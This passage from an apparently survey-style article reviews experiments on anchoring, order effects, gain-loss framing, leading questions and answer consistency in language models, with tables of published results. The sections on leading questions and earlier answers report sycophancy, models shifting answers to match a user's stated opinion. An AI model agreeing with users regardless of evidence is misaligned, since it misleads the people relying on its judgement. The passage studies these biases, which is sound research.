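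The fixed list of candidates makes the measurement precise, but it also affects what counts as anchoring. In the Gandhi example, both anchors are candidate answers, so a model that gives extra probability to any number it has just read would appear anchored even if it did not favor nearby ages. The list also excludes answers outside its range, which the model could give in an ordinary conversation.

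### When the number is evidence

These studies call such shifts a bias, which assumes that the model should have ignored the number. That assumption is right when the number is random, such as one from a slot machine. But someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords has probably chosen a number that is roughly right, and a model that does not know the answer could reasonably use it as a clue.

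In SynAnchors, the anchor would often have been a good clue, because the anchors in the higher-or-lower questions lie between half and twice the true value. One question is how many billion cubic meters of water the world's avocado growers use each year. The true value is 6.9, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85. Suppose a model would estimate 20 without an anchor and moves halfway to the anchor it is given. Its estimates are then 11.8 with the low anchor and 15.4 with the high one. Both are closer to the truth than 20, yet the anchoring index is 0.5, so the question would count as anchored.

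Now suppose the model's unaided guess is 7. Moving halfway towards each anchor gives 5.3 and 8.9. Both are further from the truth than 7, yet the index is again 0.5.

The strongest models in SynAnchors did much better with irrelevant numbers than with higher-or-lower questions. They may have sensibly ignored numbers that carried no information and used those that did. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets contain different questions and use different cutoffs.

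The objection also applies to Lou and Sun's experiments on anchoring in GPT models, published in 2026. According to Huang and colleagues, Lou and Sun presented their hints as facts or expert opinions, and it is often sensible to defer to an expert. But *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that Lou and Sun also found that anchoring persisted in stronger models even when the prompt said to ignore the hint. A hint's expert source no longer justifies following it once the user has said to ignore it.

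Realistic prompts make it even harder to isolate the effect of the number. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined models that grade other text, a common way to evaluate AI systems. When the prompt included information about an earlier evaluation, including its score, seven of the eight models gave lower scores. The effect size d, which measures a difference in standard deviations, was as large as −0.71 for Llama-3.2-3B and −0.67 for GPT-4.1. However, merely presenting the text as a revision also affected the scores, and the full prompt added more than a number, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the earlier score itself.

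A better test of the objection keeps the number the same and changes only its source. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several kinds of prompt, according to Jhang. Jhang's own experiment presented identical numbers both as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as figures from a "reliable reference source". A model that uses numbers sensibly should follow the reference figure more than the random one. Jhang calls the difference between the two anchoring indices "source selectivity".

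The experiment used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5, so the high anchor was about 2.25 times the low one. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms so that it would compare ratios instead of differences and questions with very large answers wouldn't dominate. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and open-weight gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B, which ran without reasoning. Jhang published the hypotheses and the planned tests before collecting the main data.

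Qwen3-8B almost copied the random numbers. Its index was 0.95, so its estimates were typically more than twice as high after a high number as after a low one. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.04, a difference of about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices, and neither Claude Sonnet 5.5 nor gpt-oss-120b showed significant anchoring to random numbers in the planned tests. The models responded differently to the change of source.

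These results fit the SynAnchors finding that irrelevant numbers affect stronger models less, but the questions may have been too easy to test the newest models properly. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash had memorized so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for them. A model that has memorized the answer can ignore both sources, especially since the "reliable" figures were wrong by a factor of 1.5. High source selectivity would therefore show that a model takes a number's source into account, but low selectivity could mean either that it follows random numbers or that it has already memorized the answer. Questions without memorized answers, such as the price of a particular second-hand bicycle, would be a harder test.

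### When the first number is also the last

These experiments can't show whether a model gives more weight to early or late information, because each prompt contains only one anchor. In the pelican prompt, 114 is both the first and last number the model reads before it answers. The three simple programs that return the first number, the average or the last number would all return 114 and have an anchoring index of 1.

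The two-message design in SynAnchors shows that text from an earlier message can affect a model's answer. The second message repeats the question without the anchor, so a model that used only that message would give the same range of estimates whichever anchor came first. For every model, the estimates depended on the anchor in about a third or more of the questions, by a wide enough margin to meet both criteria. However, the second message contained no new figure that might have displaced the anchor.

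The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" also comes between the anchor and the estimate, and it could carry some of the anchor's influence. For example, a model that has just replied that Norway has fewer than 2,500 fjords would contradict itself by estimating 3,000. Huang and colleagues' measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the reply carried little of the influence. But a one-word comparison is a much weaker commitment than a number, and the model never has to decide whether to change an earlier estimate in either design.

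## Experiments on the order and wording of a prompt

Researchers test whether early or late text has more influence by moving one piece of information within a prompt, or swapping two pieces, and checking whether the answer changes more than it would if they reran the same prompt. Framing experiments keep the order the same and change only the wording.

### From GPT-3 to long prompts

Recency was one of the earliest order effects that researchers reported in large language models. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues studied few-shot prompting, in which the user gives a model a few solved examples before the real question. They found that GPT-3 tended to repeat the answers that came near the end of the prompt. For instance, if the last film reviews in the examples were labeled "negative", the model became more likely to label the next review negative.

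Two years later, Liu and colleagues found a different pattern in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. In the 20-document version, they tested that document in five positions from first to last. Models used it less reliably in the middle than at either end. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reused their data in a small test of one model with 40 questions and found the highest accuracy when the document came first. With the document first, going from 10 documents to 30 hardly changed accuracy, so position mattered more than the number of documents for this model.

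*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that the middle of a long prompt is not necessarily the best part to delete, although some people have concluded that it is. Even if a model has trouble using the text there, it may still use it, and deleting that text removes any answer it contains.

Many newer models still do worse when the task is in the middle of a long prompt. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed grade-school math problems inside long filler text and tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi k2.5. In prompts of about 8,000 tokens, Kimi k2.5 solved 40% of the problems when they were in the middle, and a Qwen model solved 4%. Putting the problem in the middle twice raised Kimi k2.5's accuracy to 92% but did not help the Qwen model. Adding a copy at the end brought all nine models within 4 percentage points of their accuracy when the problem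 was only at the end. The experiment varied the position of the task itself, so the models may have lost track of what to do rather than given evidence too little weight.

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that further training on long texts made the model Hunyuan-A13B better at retrieving facts from the middle of a text. The effect of position also depends on the task. On *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, accuracy on tasks about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle. But on a task that involved filling in a missing sentence, most models did best when the sentence belonged in the middle. The benchmark's developers attribute this to superficial cues, such as words that the sentence shares with its surroundings, rather than to a better understanding of the middle.

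### One experimental result in four positions

Anchoring concerns how much weight a model gives a fact, which retrieval tests don't measure because they only check whether the model finds it. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured this weight directly. They gave models ten experimental results and a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. Nine of the results were neutral padding and always came in the same order. The other result strongly supported the hypothesis and came 1st, 4th, 7th or 10th. The model then stated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

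Igoe and colleagues expressed the differences in decibans, a logarithmic unit for odds. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, which would raise a probability of 50% to 56%. They took the model's belief when the strong result came first and subtracted its average belief for the three later positions, so a positive number means primacy:

| Model | Difference in decibans | More influential position |
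|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier version | +1.01 | First |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | First |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | First |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | First |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | No clear difference |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | Later |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | Later |

Four of the seven models gave the result more weight when it came first. Igoe and colleagues made the Ibis0 models by training Qwen3-30B on this task, so all four share the same base and don't confirm the effect independently. The effects are also small. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to later positions, but this would change a probability of 50% by less than 2 percentage points.

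An experiment can easily miss a position effect if it compares only the first and last positions. In Ibis0 without reasoning, for example, the strong result had as much influence in last place as in first.

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 under ten conditions and found that it also consistently favored early items, but this primacy effect varied at least fivefold in size across conditions.

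### Recency in tool outputs and competing claims

When a model looks up flights or hotel rooms, the booking system returns long lists of structured data. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) built such lists with about 80,000 tokens each and tested the record containing the answer at eight positions. The models tended to be more accurate when the record came late. Accuracy varied across positions by 5% for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral Large.

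Mistral Large's accuracy also fell the most with length, dropping by 91% as the lists grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, while GPT-4o's fell by 7%. Mistral Large's strong recency may therefore result from failing on very long inputs, where perhaps only the most recent text remains usable, but two models are too few to establish this.

Models can also favor the most recent text when a prompt contains claims from two sources. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) put one claim from a user and one from a document before a question, and tested both orders. The Llama and Qwen models consistently relied more on whichever claim came just before the question. This is some of the most direct evidence that later text can influence an answer more than earlier text. A prompt about a bicycle's price would be similar if it included both a friend's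 figure of $900 and a listing for $400.

However, the order effect doesn't always go in the same direction. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) gave models an image or a voice recording along with a text that contradicted it, and found that swapping their order changed the models' judgments. In a comparison without images, swapping the order of a correct text and a conflicting one had an effect of −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points across six combinations of model and test, so the swap helped in some combinations and hurt in others. In the tests with images, telling the models to trust the image in case of conflict left the order effect at 89% to 145% of its original size.

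*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between pairs of gambles. The order of the two gambles strongly influenced conversational models such as GPT-4.1, but had almost no effect on reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

### Evidence that arrives in sequence

In some experiments, researchers add evidence step by step and record the model's estimate after each step. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models points on an unknown curve and asked them to predict the rest of it after each addition. One sequence began with the most informative points, another with the least informative, and others were random. As a control, they ran the same sequences through a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves.

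The Gaussian process always ended in the same state, because its result depends only on which points it receives. The language models could end with different predictions and confidence after receiving the same points in different orders. At least some of those final answers were wrong by the standard of Bayes' rule. Confidence typically fell and then recovered, and it reached its lowest level earlier when the most informative points came first.

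These results show that order matters, but not whether early or late points carry more weight, because Lei and Cooper did not compare the two. In a separate test, they added one misleading point, which did more lasting damage when it came late. That looks like a recency effect, but a late error also leaves fewer sound points after it to correct it. The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning.

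In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play several doctors in a simulated case of a child with sudden psychiatric symptoms. They varied the order in which a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist saw the child, and at several points asked the simulated pediatrician whether an infection had caused the illness. The rheumatologist, who was open to that explanation, had the most influence when the visit came early, and the skeptical neurologist had the least influence.

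This seems to be primacy, although the information also changed with the order of visits. The simulated laboratory produced test results only when a doctor requested them, so an early rheumatologist could add findings that every later doctor would read. The doctors also talked freely, so what they said could differ between orders. The experiment, which ran each of six orders three times, shows that the order of visits matters but does not isolate the effect of position.

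### What could explain the disagreement

These experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| Experiment | What changed position | Amount of text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igoe and colleagues | One strong piece of evidence | Ten short results | Stated probability | Primacy in four related models, but not in GPT-5.6-sol or Claude Opus 5 |
| Kate and colleagues | The record with the answer | 80,000 tokens | Exact answers | Recency |
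| *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* | The task | 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | Correct solutions | Weak middle |
| *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* | A user's claim and a document's claim | Two claims | Reliance on each source | Recency |
| *Same evidence, different judgments*, text only | A correct and a conflicting text | Two texts | Change in judgments | Direction varied |

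Researchers have directly tested a few explanations for order effects. In Igoe and colleagues' experiment, reasoning shifted both Qwen3 and Ibis0 away from primacy by about half a deciban, although the estimate for Qwen3 was imprecise. Reasoning did not remove the order effect in Ibis0 but turned a slight primacy into a slight recency. The task also matters, as the missing-sentence results on MGAL show. Distance has a less consistent effect. When *Same evidence, different judgments* inserted 64 or 256 filler tokens between an image and the text, the order effect grew in five combinations of model and test and shrank in another.

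Other explanations remain untested. Very long prompts might favor recent text because models lose track of the rest, while short ones might let the first item shape how a model reads later ones. That would fit the contrast between Kate and colleagues' lists and Igoe and colleagues' ten results, but the two experiments also used different models, tasks and measures. Nobody knows whether the Qwen3 models that favored the first result would still do so in an 80,000-token prompt. Differences in training might also explain why only some models favor early evidence. It is hard to choose between these explanations based on the architecture, because the causal mask and the direct pathway can produce either bias.

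Whether the newest text has the most influence on a response depends on the model and the task. It may also depend on how the text is divided into messages, but experiments that put all the text in a single prompt do not test this.

### Gains and losses

Framing experiments often use a choice that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, between a program that saves 200 of 600 people for certain and a gamble that might save everyone. People tend to choose the certain program more often when they read that 200 people will be saved than when they read that 400 will die, although the outcome is the same.

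In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote four scenarios like this one, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and tested both wordings of each on six models that answered without reasoning. Every model chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, with drops ranging from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time when the text described what would be saved, but 38% of the time when it described what would be lost.

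The phrasing of the scenarios also affected the results. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Across these versions, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. An experiment that uses one scenario in one wording can therefore give a misleading figure, just as one anchoring question can.

The models could also read up to four cards with details about the options. GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's first fell from 60 to 36 and then rose to 66. Most of the cards' details counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option under either wording rather than protected some models from framing.

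The two wordings may also differ slightly in content. "200 people are saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 survive. "400 people will die" rules out more than 200 survivors. With cards, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the scenario with this sentence. The models may have responded to the mention of death, to the extra precision or to a famous problem from their training data, but Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which.

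Probabilities allow a cleaner comparison, because a 60% chance of success is exactly a 40% chance of not succeeding. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs in 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Seven models had to recommend whether to take an action by answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording.

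Zhang and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. In three of the models, repeating a prompt gave a different recommendation 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for a change of frame. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the recommendations differed in only 6.7% of cases, about as often as when the same prompt was repeated. Each probability implies the other, so stating both adds no information. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models were responding to the wording rather than to a difference in information.

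In real conversations, word choice can still be informative. A surgeon who mentions the failure rate instead of the success rate may be trying to warn the patient. But a large change in advice would be hard to justify on that basis, and a prompt with both numbers contains no such hint.

The two most recent results on reasoning models seem to conflict. Ge and colleagues found that gain and loss wording had almost no effect on reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, whereas GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. The tasks may explain the difference. A model choosing between two gambles with stated payoffs can calculate which is worth more. Most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios allowed no such calculation, and the models could also answer "uncertain", so a small shift in a model's judgement could change its answer. Neither group tested this explanation.

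### Leading questions

A leading question suggests the answer the user expects. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found people in real health chats asking whether a specific drug would work for their condition instead of asking which drug would be best. The leading version changes the wording, but it also names a drug, so it works partly as an anchor. An experiment on wording alone has to name the drug in both versions.

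Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, made that kind of comparison with 106 models and 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Each model answered a neutral question and two statements that ended in "right?" or "maybe?". Parikh tested both options in every decision, so a model's own preference for one name would cancel out. These are the average rates of agreement:

| Neutral question | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
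|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same question, after naming both Luna and Willow | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, the models agreed less with "right?" than with the neutral question, and this resistance appears mostly in newer models. With the wording in the first row, "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. But the size of the effect depends on the neutral question. The average drop was 17 points against "Should I go with Luna?" and only about 1 point against a question that named both options, so the choice of baseline can make the same models look resistant or neutral.

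Comparing "maybe?" with "right?" avoids this problem, and "maybe?" drew 21 to 30 points more agreement. Part of that gap may reflect a difference in meaning, because a model can accept both that Luna might be better and that Willow might be better without contradicting itself. The models could reply only "yes" or "no", so Parikh also could not tell whether a "no" meant disagreement or a refusal to choose.

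Although the models resisted "right?", they agreed more when users stated a preference in other ways. When users wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points over the neutral question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. An owner's preference is a good reason to think that Luna is the better name for a cat, so this rise is not necessarily sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the evidence. The owner's preference would be a much weaker reason to think that a bicycle is worth $900.

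Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tried to separate pressure from information by adding opposite opinions to the same question. One prompt might end with a remark that the claim is probably true, and its counterpart with "It is probably not the case." Their score is a logarithm:

score = log₁₀ (share of answers that favor a position after a push towards it ÷ share after a push away from it)

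A score of 0 means the push made no difference. If 60% of answers favor a position after a push towards it and 30% do after a push away, the ratio is 2 and the score is 0.3. On moral disputes from Reddit, the average score was 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, a ratio of about 3.3, and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a ratio of about 1.3. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly negative score on debate questions, so it tended to move away from the user's opinion.

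Greater certainty generally increased the influence of the user's opinion, especially when the user phrased it as a command. In one test, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.28 for hesitant commands to 1.83 for confident ones, but stayed close to 0 for questions. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) also compared questions with statements and, according to Bhalla and Gligorić, found substantially more sycophancy after statements.

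Parikh found that the more confident "right?" draws less agreement than "maybe?". This need not contradict Bhalla and Gligorić's result, because Parikh compared two sentences that favor the same option, while Bhalla and Gligorić compared pushes in opposite directions. They also found that statements with a tag such as "right?" had the least consistent effects across their tests. The grammar of a suggestion can apparently matter as much as how sure the user sounds.

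Bhalla and Gligorić treat any response to the user's certainty as a response to social pressure, because the user gives no new facts or arguments. That is reasonable for debate questions, where one stranger's confidence is weak evidence for an answer. On factual questions, people who are certain are often more likely to be right than people who are guessing, so a model could reasonably give their opinion somewhat more weight.

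## Experiments that show or hide the model's earlier answer

A model that has already given an estimate might revise it, defend it or answer as if it had never given one. The experiments on single prompts can't show which of these it does. The most direct test is to ask the same follow-up question twice, once with the earlier answer in the transcript and once without it.

### A first answer, visible or replaced by "xx"

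Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran this test mainly on Google's Gemma 3 12B. For each question, the model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, after adjusting them to match how often the model was right.

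A second prompt then repeated the question and added some advice. In half of the runs it also showed the model's first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead, with a note explaining the replacement. The prompt attributed the advice to another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was replaced by "xx". The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could combine any advice with any accuracy. The model then gave its final answer. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions with each of the 36 versions of the second prompt.

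Gemma 3 12B changed its earlier answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. A model that is unsure may pick the other option the second time, so some changes would happen without advice. But Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer when the answer was visible and there was no advice.

Three other models also changed their answers less often when they could see them:

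| Model | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, answer visible | Average reduction across all types of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 15.3 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | 24.5 points |

When advice opposed a visible answer, three of the four models still kept that answer more than 60% of the time. The fourth, GPT-4o, came fairly close to simply following the newest text when advice opposed its answer. Without advice, however, it changed a visible answer in only 0.7% of cases, compared with 35.2% when the answer was hidden. A fifth model, a small DeepSeek chat model that answered different questions, changed its answer more often when advice agreed with it than when advice opposed it, so Kumaran and colleagues did not analyse that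 model further.

Seeing its answer also raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase is hard to justify, because the model had picked the answer using its own probabilities, so seeing it added no information about the city. The argument is weaker for o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. Its visible answer could be the result of a calculation that is no longer in the text, although a city's latitude is mostly a matter of recall.

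### Advice measured against Bayes' rule

Since the prompt states how accurate the adviser is, Bayes' rule gives a correct final confidence. Suppose the model is 75% confident in option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses a. The adviser would make this choice 30% of the time if b were right and 70% of the time if a were right, so:

confidence in b = (0.75 × 0.3) ÷ (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.225 ÷ 0.4 = 0.56

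The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the adviser had chosen b, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.875. The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, which is doubtful because the prompt says the two were trained on the same data.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B lost on average 2.58 times as much confidence after opposing advice as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example, a drop of that size would lower its confidence to about 0.27, and it would switch its answer to a. Its response to agreeing advice was almost correct. It gained 1.095 times as much confidence as it should have, which would raise its confidence in the example to 0.89 instead of 0.875. The ratios for opposing and agreeing advice were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. The researchers could not measure o1-preview's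 confidence because OpenAI does not give access to the necessary probabilities.

The confidence level at which a model switches its answer shows the same overreaction. By Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. With its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not until its confidence reached 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60% and 0.96 for one with 70%. The first result is the most striking because, on a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss.

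When the model can see its earlier answer, the two errors have opposite effects on its confidence in that answer. Overreaction to opposing advice lowers it, while overconfidence in the visible answer raises it. In Gemma 3 27B, these effects almost canceled out. After opposing advice, its confidence averaged 0.34 below the Bayesian value with the answer hidden, but only 0.01 above it with the answer visible. GPT-4o overreacted more strongly, and its confidence stayed 0.25 too low even when it could see its answer. A model that seems to revise its estimates sensibly may therefore have two biases that happen to balance on average but might not balance on a different kind of question.

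Kumaran and colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They also fitted a statistical model with these two effects to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions, and it predicted Gemma's behavior on math problems well.

### Copying, or loyalty to its own answer

A model might keep a visible answer by copying it, without considering the question again. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. Averaged over all types of advice, the model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the transcript showed its real answer. The model was therefore not just copying, but it still kept the inserted error about a quarter of the time.

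Models might also keep a visible answer because they give more weight to text in the context window than to what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context window. Gemma 3 12B still changed its earlier answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

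The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the model staying consistent with its own answers, not from anchoring on whatever answer it sees. However, the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is a reason to give its answer less weight.

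Other experiments support the idea that models prefer their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked six open-weight models how likely it was to be correct. The models' confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's message, depending on how the researchers measured it. The researchers inserted all four options of each multiple-choice question in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the role label was enough to raise confidence even if the model had not produced the answer.

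The effect can also be very small. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked 40 model versions to rate answers on a seven-point scale. The same text scored 0.105 points higher when the prompt attributed it to the model doing the rating rather than to another model.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) found no detectable difference between presenting a model's earlier answer as its own and presenting it as someone else's. Qwen3.5-27B first answered multiple-choice questions with a few sentences of reasoning. Ni then showed it this text either as its own previous message or as "another participant's worked solution", followed by a note that another participant had chosen a different, wrong option. On questions that the model got right only some of the time, when the earlier text was left out, 27.6% of its correct answers became wrong after the note. Showing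 the text as the model's own reduced the note's effect by 22.3 percentage points, and showing it as someone else's reduced it by 22.2. When the note included a persuasive false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points.

Ni's result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one, because Kumaran and colleagues showed the model a single letter, whereas Ni's text included reasoning. A good argument is equally useful whoever wrote it, but the usefulness of an answer without reasoning depends on how much the reader trusts its source. Ni's runs with a quoted answer and no reasoning are the closest match to the single-letter experiment, but about a fifth of them hit a length limit, too many to draw a conclusion. The two experiments also used different models.

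A visible answer is just as persistent when it is wrong. When Qwen3.5-27B had answered incorrectly, a short note with the right answer fixed 80.2% of the errors if the first answer was absent, but only 23.3% if the model could see its earlier reasoning and answer. Part of this gap existed even without the note, since the model corrected 8.5% of its errors on its own when the earlier answer was visible and 21.4% when it was absent. A correct explanation fixed 71.4% of the errors even with the earlier answer visible. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models and found that the text written with an answer did more to keep it stable when nobody objected than when a user later challenged it.

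### Replacing an answer or leaving it out

Hiding an answer behind "xx" is not quite the same as removing it, since the model can still tell that it gave one. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested both on four open-weight models. Each model completed a factual statement, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, and a moderator asked the model to complete the statement again. The researchers used only facts that the model knew. These are the shares of cases in which it adopted the wrong answer:

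| Model | First answer visible | Replaced by "(answer submitted)" | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

In three cases, a model gave in less often when it could see its own earlier answer, and the effect was very large in Qwen3.5-4B. Llama-3.1-8B gave in more often when its answer was visible. However, the researchers used a chat format only for Llama-3.1-8B, with the other participants' statements inside a user message, while the other models continued a plain transcript. Either the model or the format could explain the reversal. Ni and Zou treat all these comparisons as exploratory.

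The placeholder itself may have an effect. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions with "(answer submitted)" in the transcript and on 62% when it had not answered before, though the moderator's request also differed slightly. Kumaran and colleagues had no condition without a first answer, so the "xx" may account for part of their gap. The "xx" probably had little effect on its own, since Gemma 3 12B's average confidence was almost exactly right when both its answer and the advice were hidden, but it could have made the model more receptive to advice.

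These short exchanges are artificial, and other researchers have instead removed models' replies from real chats.

### Earlier scores in automated grading

The earlier assessment in a prompt often comes from another system, or from a previous round of the same process. The grading experiment in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested this case with three versions of a prompt:

| Version | Information about earlier rounds |
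|---|---|
| No metadata | None |
| Revision wording | A statement that the submission is a revision |
| Prior score | The same statement, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score |

Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing score. All three versions used the same texts. Every prior score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text's quality, but the models were not told this.

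Compared with no metadata, the prior-score version lowered the average score by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model with no clear change. These shifts can affect decisions. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 with GPT-4.1.

Subtracting the effect of the revision wording does not isolate the effect of the prior score, because the prior-score version also adds the attempt number, and a fourth attempt suggests that three others have failed. Any prior score below 4 also implies that the previous draft did not pass. A grader could give a lower score for either reason without anchoring on the prior score.

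To isolate the effect of the prior score, the researchers changed only that score and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They did this in two small tests of GPT-4.1, using prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. On a summarization task, each additional point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27 points, an anchoring index of about 0.27. On a creative writing task, adding the metadata usually changed the first digit of the new score from 5 to 4, and the value of the prior score made almost no difference to that digit. So the number itself influenced the grade in the first task, while most of the effect in the second seems to have come from the presence of an earlier, failed evaluation. Two tasks are too few to tell which result is more typical.

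The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on data from a company that checks marketing messages for prohibited content. They used 222 messages that an older classifier had put in the wrong category. The model corrected 21.6% of these errors with no metadata, 23.0% with the revision wording and 11.3% when the prompt included the old label. The revision wording therefore can't explain the drop, although the prompt with the label again differed in more than one way. Giving an earlier label some weight is not necessarily a mistake, since the classifier had been right about half the time with three categories to choose from. But this test included only messages it had got wrong, so relying on the label could only reduce accuracy.

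### Choices that a model never writes down

In all of these experiments, the earlier assessment was in the text at some point, even if it was later removed. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Luo, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model keeps to a choice it never states. They gave a model a numbered list of ten items and told it to pick one secretly, then answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. The items were numbers below 100 in one game and things such as a panda or the Eiffel Tower in the other.

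After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had picked. They left this exchange out of the main game, so the choice never appeared in the game's text. Where possible, they set the models to always give their most likely answer, so that random variation wouldn't be mistaken for a change in the model's choice.

The choice rarely stayed the same. These are the shares of turns in which it changed, for models answering without reasoning:

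| Model | Numbers | Things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
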